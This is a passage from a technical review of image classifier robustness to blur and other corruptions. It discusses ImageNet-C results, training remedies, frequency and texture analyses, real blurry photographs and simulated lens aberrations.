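| Frosted glass | 82.6% | 74% | 89 | 126 |
| Motion | 78.6% | 61% | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom | 79.8% | 64% | 80 | 110 |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 55% | 77 | 111 |

Defocus and frosted glass are about equally hard for AlexNet. ResNet-50 improves on AlexNet by about 20 points on defocus but only 9 on frosted glass. This may be because frosted glass scrambles pixels and so creates false detail, while defocus mostly removes detail, though Hendrycks and Dietterich did not test this.

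VGG-11, a shallower relative of VGG-16, did worse than AlexNet on pixelation, with a CE of 107. Its average error works out at about 77%, compared with AlexNet's 72%, although its error on clean photographs was 12.5 points lower. The block edges may be the cause. VGG networks begin with filters 3 pixels wide, which can respond strongly to the edge of a single block, while AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and cover several blocks at once. But filter size can't be the whole explanation, because VGG-19 scored 102 and a version with batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of each layer during training, scored 85 with filters of the same size.

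The finding that drew most attention was Hendrycks and Dietterich's conclusion that the newer networks did better on damaged photographs mainly because they were better on photographs in general. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the mean relative CE rose from 100 to 105.0, and VGG-11's was 123.3. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, AlexNet lost about 35 points of accuracy and ResNet-50 about 37.

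"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" concludes that "our 'superhuman' classifiers are decidedly subhuman", but it did not test people on ImageNet-C, so its data don't establish this. The relative score also slightly penalizes accurate networks because they have more accuracy to lose. AlexNet's clean accuracy is 56.5%, while ResNet-50's is 76.1%. Under defocus blur, AlexNet keeps 32% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 51%. This is a large improvement, but their relative CEs are nearly equal, at 100 and 97. Under frosted glass blur, they keep 31% and 35%, so the claim of little progress holds by either measure.

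Some other designs in the same paper had lower corruption error than ResNet-50. ResNeXt-50, which splits each layer into parallel branches, had a clean error only one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 68.2 and its mean relative CE was 88.6. The larger ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2 and a mean relative CE of 80.1. DenseNet-121, whose layers pass their outputs directly to many later layers, had a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE, 73.4.

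### Remedies that failed

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe in an appendix several failed attempts to lower ResNet-50's mCE. The most instructive for blur was denoising each picture before classification with non-local means, which averages similar patches of an image. They set the filter's strength from an estimate of the noise in the picture, so clean images should have passed through almost unchanged. However, the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They attribute this to the filter removing subtle detail even from pictures without noise. In effect it blurred them slightly, and the damage on the other corruptions outweighed the gains on noise.

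The ImageNet-C paper also tests stability training, in which a network learns to give the same output for a photograph and a noisy copy of it. ResNet-50 was fine-tuned this way for five epochs at several noise strengths. Every version had a higher mCE than the original network, and none did better even on kinds of noise it had not trained on.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried classifying ten crops of each picture and averaging the predictions. This raised accuracy on both clean and damaged photographs, so it added no robustness beyond the general gain, and it required ten times as much computation. They also tested the idea that simpler networks generalize better. A small, heavily pruned network called CondenseNet had an mCE of 80.8, and a version pruned further had 84.6. Both were slightly less robust than larger networks of similar accuracy.

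### Training on the test corruptions

Fine-tuning had already shown that a network trained on a particular blur can recover most of its accuracy on that blur. Training on ImageNet-C's own corruptions would therefore produce scores that overstate how well a network handles unfamiliar damage. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), banned training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages it and asks researchers to disclose it. Researchers may use ordinary cropping and mirroring, other distortions such as uniform noise, and any additional training sets.

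In support of the rule, Hendrycks and Dietterich cite Vasiljevic and colleagues to argue that fine-tuning on one blur isn't enough to handle others. Vasiljevic and colleagues' own conclusion was less harsh, since they found that training on camera shake also helped a great deal with defocus. So even if specific corruptions are banned from training, a network can still learn to handle one blur by training on another. The 2018 version offered the extra corruptions, including Gaussian blur, for training, and a network trained on those images would have already seen three of the five defocus widths as Gaussian blur.

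*AugMix* (2019) shows how hard it is to separate training augmentations from test corruptions. The method overlays several randomly altered copies of a photograph on the original. It leaves out changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, along with Cutout, which blanks out part of the picture, because these might overlap with the ImageNet-C tests. The usual sharpness operation can blur a picture as well as sharpen it, so leaving it out removed an obvious source of blur from training.

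*AugMix* still introduces some blur because it also shifts and rotates copies of a photograph before overlaying them. Averaging a photograph with copies moved a few pixels sideways is a convolution with a kernel of a few separate dots, which amounts to a crude motion blur. So the training pictures can still resemble the test images, even though the method follows the rule.

*AugMix* reports gains on every corruption, including the blurs, in CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with images 32 pixels wide. These gains may not carry over to ordinary photographs. In 2018, Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

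### Newer networks and web-scale training

Newer models have improved on the 2019 scores. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a vision transformer with about 7 billion parameters, trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. To test it on ImageNet, its developers left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The model scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2.

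These figures appear to be mCEs, in which case the matching figure for ResNet-50 is 76.7. If they are plain error rates, it is about 61%. Either way, the improvement is very large and overturns the old finding about relative robustness. DINOv3's clean error is 11.6%, and the 15 corruptions raise it by an average of roughly 4 points if the score is an mCE, or 8 if it is an error rate. They raised ResNet-50's error by an average of about 37 points.

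Clean accuracy also predicts these scores less well than it did in 2019, when networks with similar clean errors had fairly similar CEs. SigLIP 2, which was trained on images with captions, gets 89.1% on clean photographs, slightly more than DINOv3's 88.4%, but scores 30.0 on ImageNet-C. DINOv2 gets 87.3% on clean photographs, less than SigLIP 2, but beats it on ImageNet-C by about 6 points.

The meaning of the improvement depends on the networks' training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that blur, noise and JPEG damage are common on the web, so a network trained on web images has already been exposed to most of ImageNet-C's corruptions. A good score may therefore reflect familiarity with blur rather than an ability to handle new corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule doesn't prevent this, since it lets researchers add any training set they like.

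Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence. They searched LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar damage. They also measured the distance between collections using FID, which compares the statistics of features that a network extracts from each. LAION's distance was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from LAION-C, their own new benchmark of six highly artificial distortions. Finally, they compared scores on versions of both benchmarks with only 16 broad classes. Modern networks had levelled off at high accuracy on ImageNet-C, and their accuracy fell little even at high severity. Their scores on LAION-C were lower and much more spread out.

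This evidence makes the argument plausible but does not prove it for blur. The search found blurred pictures in LAION but did not measure how many there are. The FID of 40 is for the whole benchmark, so defocus blur alone might be closer to LAION or further away. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, high scores on ImageNet-C could come from better generalization just as well as from familiar images. They did not run a direct test, which would involve removing blurred pictures from a web-scale training set, retraining the network and measuring how far its blur scores fall.

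Li and colleagues' own results give some support to the idea that networks have become better at handling unfamiliar images. The best network averaged 67.5% accuracy on LAION-C, whose distortions are probably rare in web images, against 55.2% for the best of 19 human participants and 19.9% for a ResNet-50. Networks that did well on ImageNet-C also tended to do well on LAION-C. However, some of the distortions cover nearly all of the object, and the researchers suspect that networks identify those pictures partly from the background.

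LAION-C can't replace ImageNet-C as a test of blur, because none of its six distortions is a blur. The nearest is probably "mosaic", which divides the picture into tiles and replaces each with another photograph of similar average colour. Like pixelation, this keeps the coarse layout of colours, but it fills every tile with misleading detail. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large network on LAION-C's distortions, its accuracy on mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, which suggests that, as with VGG-16 and blur, much of the information that seemed lost was still in the picture.

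A good blur score from a network trained on web images shows that the blurred pictures still contain enough detail to classify. The network may have learned to classify them from blurred training pictures, or it may rely less on fine detail than ResNet-50 did, so the score no longer distinguishes between the explanations for why networks fail.

### One number for 15 corruptions

The four blurs make up only 27% of the mCE, and blur removes fine detail from an image while noise adds it. A method that lowers each of the three noise scores by 30 points lowers the mCE by 6 points, even if its blur scores don't improve. If all four blur scores also worsened by 10 points, the mCE would still fall by 3.3 points.

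Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives more weight to easier tests. Cutting a network's error by 10 points at every severity lowers its CE by 12 on defocus but by 18 on brightness, one of the easiest tests, because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness.

One possible explanation for why networks fail on blur is that they rely too much on texture. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary photographs and copies repainted in the styles of other images, which makes texture a less reliable clue. This training lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. If the explanation is right, the training should help with blur, but we can't tell from the average whether the gain came from the blur tests or from the other eleven.

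Averaging over severities hides just as much variation. ResNet-50's error on defocus blur averages about 62%, but Caglar and colleagues measured 88% at the strongest setting. Anyone choosing a network for a badly focused camera would need the error at each severity rather than the mean.

Even DINOv3's 19.6 is compatible with a poor defocus score. If it is an mCE, and the other 14 corruptions did not raise its error at all, the defocus score could be as high as 83, which is worse than ResNet-50's 75. Nothing suggests that DINOv3 is that bad at defocus, but only a separate score for each corruption could rule it out.

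## What noise training and filtered images reveal about reliance on fine detail

Training on noise, unlike fine-tuning on blurred photographs, can help show whether a network does poorly on blurred photographs because blur is unfamiliar or because the network relies on fine detail. Random grain obscures fine detail without blurring anything, so if a network trained on grainy photographs does better on blurred ones, familiarity with blur can't be the reason. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) studied this effect in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They first asked how well a network can classify from only the coarse part of a photograph, or only the fine part.

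Yin and colleagues trained networks on filtered ImageNet photographs and tested them on photographs filtered in the same way. Their low-pass filter lays out an image's stripe patterns on a grid with the broadest in the middle, sets everything outside a central square to zero, and converts what remains back into an image. Their high-pass filter does the same, but with the finest patterns in the middle.

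Accuracy was still above 30% when a severe low-pass filter made the photographs look like globs of colour. It was above 50% with severe high-pass filtering, which left the images so faint that the researchers had to rescale the brightness to make their content visible.

With a milder filter, which kept only a 45-by-45 square of the 224-by-224 patterns that make up each image, a ResNet-50 trained on the filtered images scored 70.8% top-1, compared with 76.2% for the same design on full photographs. This filter discards 96% of the patterns, including all vertical and horizontal stripes less than about 10 pixels apart. A network trained without this fine detail therefore loses only about 5 points. The ordinary ResNet-50, by contrast, lost an average of 26 points on the defocus test in ImageNet-C, where the middle severity first erases stripes at about the same spacing.

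### Making a Fourier sensitivity map

The filtering experiments show what a photograph contains, but not which parts of it an ordinary network uses. To study that, Yin and colleagues added stripes to test photographs, one pattern at a time. Each pattern has a single spacing and direction and is scaled to a fixed strength. They added it to each colour channel of every photograph with a random sign, which decides where the light and dark stripes fall. They then plotted the network's error rate for each pattern as the colour of one cell in a grid, with the broadest stripes at the centre and the finest at the edges.

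The patterns in the main ImageNet map had a strength of 15.7, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixels in a channel. Spread over 224 × 224 pixels, the typical change is 7% of the brightness range. The subject stays recognizable, but some of these patterns cut accuracy to below 30%. The map covers only the central 63 × 63 cells, so its finest vertical stripes are about 7 pixels apart. An ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to nearly all the patterns except the very broadest.

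Yin and colleagues then mapped a ResNet-50 trained on photographs to which they had added noise with a standard deviation drawn at random between 0 and 40% of the brightness range. This network tolerated fine stripes much better than the ordinary network did, but the broadest stripes slightly worse.

The map is only indirect evidence about blur, because it measures the harm from adding patterns, while blur removes them. Adding false stripes 7 pixels apart might cause errors even in a network that doesn't rely on real stripes at that spacing.

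### Why would noise training help with blur?

Ford and colleagues found that training networks on noisy images made them better at handling noise and many kinds of blur, but worse at handling fog and low contrast. The improvement on blur may be surprising, since noise adds fine detail and blur removes it. Yin and colleagues set out to explain these results.

The proposed explanation is based on the difference between the damaged image and the original. For noise, this difference has equal energy at all frequencies. Photographs have most of their energy in broad patterns, so noise obscures the fine ones first. For blur, the difference is the lost detail, which is mostly fine. A network that has stopped using fine patterns should therefore be unaffected by noise or blur. Fog and low contrast mainly change broad patterns, so they should do more harm to a network that relies more heavily on those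 patterns.

Yin and colleagues tested this by measuring the share of each corruption's energy that lies at high frequencies:

high-frequency share = ‖H(damaged − original)‖² ÷ ‖damaged − original‖²

Here H is a high-pass filter and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared pixel values. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training helped more against corruptions with a higher share of high-frequency energy and hurt performance on those with the lowest share. Low-pass filtering the network's input had the same effect.

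The ImageNet results are less clear-cut. This table gives top-1 accuracy for four ResNet-50s, averaged over the five severities. The low-pass network uses the 45-pattern square, and the high-pass network lost only the broadest patterns.

| Test | Ordinary | Noise training | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
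| Frosted glass | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Pixelation | 58.3% | 61.7% | 67.9% | 52.4% |
| Defocus | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Zoom | 36.6% | 36.5% | 41.8% | 28.3% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

(Some of these accuracies are much higher than the published ImageNet-C results for ResNet-50. Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead of using the compressed image files, so the columns are best compared only with each other.)

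Noise training gained 25 points on noise and lost about 10 on fog, as the explanation predicts. But it gained under 3 points on defocus and nothing on zoom. The only large gain among the blurs was on frosted glass, whose false detail somewhat resembles noise. On the small CIFAR images, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 79.1% but lowered it slightly on defocus and by nearly 4 points on motion blur. Noise training therefore helps with some blurs but hardly helps with out-of-focus photographs, probably the most common case in practice.

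Two things could explain the weak result. First, the stronger defocus settings erase stripes up to 16 pixels apart, but grain may leave such coarse patterns usable, so training on grain would not discourage the network from relying on them. Second, the grain varied in strength down to zero during training, so the network could have learned to use fine detail whenever a picture has no visible grain. That would fit its loss of only 2 points on undamaged photographs, but the network would then also rely on fine detail in blurred photographs, which have no grain either. Yin and colleagues tested neither explanation.

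The low-pass network does better on every blur in the table, though it scores lower on undamaged photographs. This doesn't settle the question of reliance on fine detail, because a low-pass filter is a blur, so the network was trained only on blurred photographs.

Frequency content alone also doesn't explain how training on noise affects accuracy on fog. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same frequency content as fog and trained a network on it. This cut accuracy on fog at the highest severity from 74% to 46%, when it should have helped if only frequencies mattered. They suggest that a network can easily learn to do without high frequencies, but not without the low ones, where photographs have most of their energy.

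### Paying for robustness

Giving up fine detail lowers accuracy on good photographs, which are the majority. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) tried to avoid this loss by training two networks with opposite weaknesses and averaging their predictions.

For the network that was to withstand high-frequency damage, they added a penalty during training on the output of the first convolutional layer. The penalty sums the differences between neighbouring values:

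penalty = Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|

A filter that responds erratically to fine detail produces a large sum, so training favours smoother responses. Saikia and colleagues also fine-tuned this network on Gaussian noise and slight Gaussian blur, and the other network on contrast changes. The table shows results for a small ResNet on 100 ImageNet classes, with AugMix training in every version. The right-hand column is the plain average error rate on damaged images, not divided by AlexNet's errors.

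| Training | Error, undamaged | Error, damaged |
|---|---|---|
| *AugMix* only | 11.8% | 40.9% |
| With the penalty | 14.8% | 35.9% |
| With noise and blur | 13.2% | 32.5% |
| With the penalty, noise and blur | 16.0% | 31.5% |
| With contrast changes | 11.8% | 39.1% |
| Average of the last two networks | 11.7% | 25.9% |

The penalty in the second row contains no blur, yet Saikia and colleagues report that it lowered the error on every corruption that affects high frequencies, including the blurs. Both networks in the comparison had the slight blur that comes with *AugMix*, so that blur can't explain the difference. This test is close to the experiment that could separate the explanations, since it discourages the use of fine detail and then measures error on unfamiliar blur. The improvement suggests that reliance on fine detail does cause some of the failures.

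The penalty added 3 percentage points of error on undamaged photographs, an increase that the pair of networks avoided. With full-size ResNet-50s on all 1,000 classes, the pair had a clean error of 22.7% and an mCE of 47.9, compared with 24.0% and 51.9 for two networks without opposite weaknesses. Either pair needs twice the computation of a single network. Contrast training also helped with fog, frost and brightness, though it made results on blur worse. Low-frequency training can therefore sometimes help, despite the failure with fog-like noise.

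In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added randomly chosen stripe patterns from the sensitivity map to the alterations that *AugMix* draws on during training. On CIFAR-10 images with stripes added at one moderate strength, the average error fell from 28% to 9%, and the error for the most harmful single pattern fell from 83% to 15%. Error on undamaged images rose by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100.

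However, average error on the damaged CIFAR-10 images fell only from 10.9% to 9.9%. The largest gains were on noise and on digital damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression. On most other corruptions, apparently including blur, Soklaski and colleagues did about as well as plain *AugMix*. So a network can become almost immune to added stripes at every frequency without getting much better at classifying images that have lost real detail.

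### Texture and shape

Dodge and Karam guessed that blur harms classification by removing texture. This fits the argument by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, that CNNs identify objects mainly by surface patterns. They made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin, using software that repaints one picture in the style of another. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

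Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn shape, because local texture is often enough to classify the images. A modified ResNet-50 that saw only patches 9 pixels wide, without information about their arrangement, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy. To make texture useless, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The patch network's accuracy on these images was only 10.0%. A normal ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time when the two conflicted.

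Training on the paintings and the photographs together lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, but the mCE is an average across corruption types, so it doesn't show the effect on blur alone. The paper's appendix lists the scores separately. All the figures below except the first row are corruption errors, so lower is better.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Photographs | Paintings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy, undamaged | 76.1% | 60.2% | 74.6% |
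| Three noise tests, average | 81.3 | 72.2 | 67.0 |
| Defocus | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 |
| Frosted glass | 88.6 | 85.0 | 81.9 |
| Motion | 78.0 | 79.7 | 69.4 |
| Zoom | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 |
| Pixelation | 76.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
| mCE | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 |

Joint training improved the noise scores by 14 points on average and the four blur scores by 5, with no real gain on zoom blur. Most of the improvement in mCE came from corruptions other than blur.

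The network trained only on paintings is a bigger problem for the texture explanation. Its strong preference for shape should have protected it, but its defocus score got much worse. Its lower accuracy on all photographs explains only part of this. In the defocus test it kept 45% of its undamaged accuracy, compared with 51% for the ordinary network and 58% for the one trained on both. In separate tests, Geirhos and colleagues found that blur was the only kind of distortion that affected the painting-trained network more than the ordinary one. They suggest that paintings contain unusually many high frequencies and that the network had learned to rely on sharp edges.

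If that's right, "texture or shape" is the wrong distinction for studying blur, because a crisp outline is both shape and fine detail. Blur weakens both an elephant's wrinkles and the thin line where the elephant meets the sky, and a network can depend on either.

### Taking clues away

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a network doesn't necessarily need the clue it follows when clues conflict. They also criticize the test itself. The repainted images had texture all over the background as well as on the object, and the "texture" often included pieces of recognizable shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

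They instead take one clue away from an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. To disrupt local shape, they cut each photograph into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. The network kept only 28%, while 20 human participants kept 76%. They conclude that CNNs depend more on local shape than on texture. The choice of photographs may have favored the network, though, since the researchers had picked mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

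Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that shuffling a picture may simply do more damage than smoothing it. For *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, they looked for blurs and distortions that did equal damage. Their measure begins with hand-designed features of 800 photographs in 16 categories. They divide the spread between categories by the spread within them and call the ratio J. The damage is then:

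damage = 1 − J(altered photographs) ÷ J(original photographs)

One study compared Gaussian blur with a distortion that warps the picture like a rubber sheet. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues' results would suggest.

The measure is open to doubt because Jiang and colleagues fitted it to the same 800 photographs that they then altered, using up to 512 dimensions, so it may partly reflect quirks of those pictures. It is also unclear whether the result is about texture. Burgert and colleagues measured what each filter removes and found that a Gaussian blur of σ = 2 reduced their texture index to 35% of its original value and their shape index to 66%. For the bilateral filter, the figures were 52% and 80%. CNNs may therefore cope fairly well when surfaces lose their texture but edges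 stay sharp, and badly when both texture and sharp edges are lost, which would make the two papers compatible.

### The frequencies people use

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues measured which frequencies matter to people and networks in the same task. They turned ImageNet photographs grey, cut the contrast to 20% and added noise confined to a band of frequencies one octave wide, so that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Fourteen people and 76 networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the results. The width of the "channel" is the width of this curve at half its height.

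The human channel was 1.0 octave wide. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves to nearly 6, so noise too fine or too coarse to bother people still caused them to make mistakes. Networks with narrower channels tended to choose shape over texture more often, and channel width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in this preference between networks.

The measurements don't support the conclusion that people rely on coarse patterns and networks on fine ones. Human sensitivity typically peaks at 28 to 56 cycles across the image, or stripes 8 to 4 pixels apart in a picture 224 pixels wide. A blur of σ = 2 removes most of the contrast at a spacing of 8 pixels and nearly all of it at 4. If people can still name the objects in photographs blurred that much, they must be able to switch to coarser patterns when these finer ones are missing. Subramanian and colleagues didn't test filtering,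 and they note that filtering frequencies out and masking them with noise give different results in people.

### Transformers

The transformer ViT-B had the narrowest channel of the networks, at 2.3 octaves. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than CNNs under both blur and warping. One possible reason is self-attention, the operation that passes information between a transformer's patches. *Beyond Compression* (2026), a paper on how vision networks represent spatial frequencies, cites earlier work arguing that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter and weakens high frequencies further at each layer.

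Training may matter as much as design, however. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled photographs, compared with 28% for one with basic training. ConvNeXt-V2 kept 65%. When researchers compare an old CNN with a recent transformer, they can easily attribute an improvement to the architecture that came from the training recipe. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of transformers in earlier robustness studies depended strongly on how the networks were trained, and they limit their own claim to the models they tested.

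## Blur from real lenses

Nearly all the experiments so far blurred sharp photographs by computer, usually with one kernel for the whole picture. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) checked whether such tests predict results on photographs blurred by a camera. They built a collection called Real Blurry Images, with 1,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry".

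The networks tested were an ordinary ResNet-50 and nine alternatives. Some had trained on altered photographs, including noisy ones, repainted ones and *AugMix* blends. DeepAugment, a method introduced in the same paper, passes each training photograph through a network built to compress or enlarge images, but with its internal workings randomly scrambled, to produce oddly distorted copies. Others were a deeper network, a network with added self-attention, and one that had first trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled photographs as the standard ImageNet training set. The last used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny changes computed to fool it.

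The table gives top-1 error rates. The column for simulated blur averages the four blurs in ImageNet-C.

| Network | Undamaged ImageNet | Simulated blur | Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| With noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| With repainted photographs | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% |
| With self-attention | 22.4% | 62% | 56.5% |
| With ImageNet-21K | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
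| With *AugMix* | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-152 (deeper) | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |
| With DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| With DeepAugment and *AugMix* | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| With adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

Eight of the alternatives made fewer errors than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both simulated and real blur, while adversarial training increased errors on both. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that everything that helps on ImageNet-C also helps with real blur, so the simulated test is a fair substitute for real blur.

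Gains on simulated blur carry over only partly to real blur. DeepAugment and AugMix together removed 20 points of error on simulated blur but only 7 on real blur. The simulated test also overstates some methods' gains more than others'. On ImageNet-C's simulated blur, AugMix beats the deeper network by 4 points and ImageNet-21K training by 5, but on the real photographs all three are within half a point of each other.

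A thousand photographs is also a small sample. An error rate near 55% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparisons between two networks are somewhat more precise because both are tested on the same pictures. If exactly one of the two networks is right for each of 150 pictures, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest, the difference in their error rates has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Any one of the gains of around 2 points from noise, repainting and self-attention could therefore be chance. The gains of 4 points or more are much less likely to be.

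The search could find a picture only if someone had noticed and mentioned its blur and named its subject, which leaves out slight blur and pictures blurred beyond recognition. The search term also covers missed focus, camera shake and deliberate effects, so the result can't show whether the defocus test in particular predicts error on real defocus. Some of the 58.7% error surely comes from bad light or awkward framing, which tend to accompany blur in snapshots, but there is no way to subtract it without sharp versions of the same photographs.

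### Does synthetic robustness carry over?

Hendrycks and colleagues were partly answering an argument in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which draws on far more data. The paper evaluated 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions, including 38 kinds of computer-made corruption and seven sets of unmodified images. It found that robustness to the synthetic changes was "at most weakly predictive" of robustness on the unmodified images.

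Their main complaint about earlier work is that it confuses robustness with general accuracy, the problem that the relative CE also addresses. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to 78 ordinary networks that predicts accuracy on the harder test from standard accuracy, and measured how far each network lies above it:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

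Most methods claimed to be robust were close to the curve. The main exceptions used much more training data, and even they gained only a point or two on sets of newly collected photographs.

A network can be above the curve and still be less accurate than an ordinary one. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks were 6.7 points above the curve on average, but those based on ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50.

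Better general accuracy can't explain most of the gains on Real Blurry Images. The network trained with DeepAugment and *AugMix* has a 7-point gain over the plain ResNet-50 on blurred photographs, yet it makes slightly more errors on undamaged ones, 24.2% against 23.9%. General accuracy also can't explain the small gains from training on noise and on repainted photographs. It may explain some of the deeper network's gain, since that network was already 2.2 points better on undamaged photographs.

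The two papers also disagree less than their abstracts suggest. None of the seven image sets that Taori and colleagues used was chosen for blur. They contain new photographs of the same classes, objects in unusual settings, video frames, and pictures selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. There is no obvious reason why training a network to handle simulated defocus should help it recognise a chair lying on its side. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same limit in their own tests on shop fronts. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shops had an error rate of 27% there and 57% in France, and none of the augmentations they tried made much difference. Performance on simulated blur seems to predict performance on real blur reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how a network handles other changes in images.

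### What real lenses do wrong

A disk kernel models a perfect lens that is out of focus. Real lenses also have aberrations, faults that spread light even when the focus is right. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, built the OpticsBench benchmark to test how well classifiers handle these faults. They built it because makers of car cameras work under cost pressure, lenses vary in production, and heat can change a lens over its lifetime.

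An ideal lens turns the light from a point into a wave shaped like part of a sphere, which shrinks to a point on the sensor. A real lens leaves parts of that wave slightly ahead or behind. Opticians describe the error with Zernike modes, a set of standard patterns over the round opening of the lens. Any error is a weighted sum of these patterns, much as any image is a sum of stripes, and the weights are in wavelengths of light. If E is the total error at each place in the opening, the kernel is, apart from scale:

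kernel = |F(opening × exp(−2πiE))|²

Here F is the Fourier transform, i is the square root of −1, and "opening" is 1 inside the circle and 0 outside.

OpticsBench uses eight blur modes: defocus, spherical aberration, and two orientations each of astigmatism, coma and trefoil. Spherical aberration focuses light from the rim of the lens at a different distance from light through the middle, which gives a point a halo. Astigmatism focuses detail in two perpendicular directions at different distances, so a point can become a streak or a cross. Coma stretches a point into a comet shape, and trefoil gives it three lobes. The kernels also differ between the red, green and blue channels, because glass bends different colours by different amounts.

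The eight modes, each at five severities, give 40 kernels. To make the comparison fair, Müller and colleagues matched each kernel to the ImageNet-C defocus disk of the same severity. They adjusted the weights in steps of a tenth of a wavelength and compared how much contrast each kernel preserved in four directions. They also compared the kernels' shapes and their effects on two test charts, one with a slanted edge and one covered in random disks. The benchmark groups the modes into four tests, pairing defocus with spherical aberration.

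The researchers ran 70 networks on the full ImageNet version. Under the strongest astigmatism, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost almost 65 points of accuracy and one trained with DeepAugment lost 52. So DeepAugment, which helped with photographs from Flickr, also helps with simulated aberrations, but most of the accuracy loss remains.

The table shows DenseNet-161's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. The model scored 79.2% on sharp photographs. The last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on optical blur.

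| Test | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Severity 3, blur-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C disk | 55.5% | 32.0% | 14.5% | 50.4% |
| Defocus and spherical | 49.9% | 27.0% | 13.2% | 56.7% |
| Astigmatism | 50.3% | 26.8% | 12.3% | 57.0% |
| Coma | 54.3% | 29.5% | 20.6% | 57.8% |
| Trefoil | 57.3% | 30.1% | 20.9% | 59.7% |

At severity 3, the disk is the mildest of the five blurs. At severity 5, coma and trefoil are about 6 points milder than the disk. Some of these differences may come from imperfect matching, since a lopsided kernel can't match a round one in every direction. But they are small next to the total loss. At severity 3, the network loses between 47 and 52 points under each of the five blurs, so the disk is a good guide to how bad a lens fault of that width will be.

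### Rankings

Müller and colleagues are more worried about rankings. They call the disk a weak proxy because the 70 networks' ranking under the disk only loosely matched their ranking under the aberrations. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.276. Tau is the share of network pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so, ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 64% of pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

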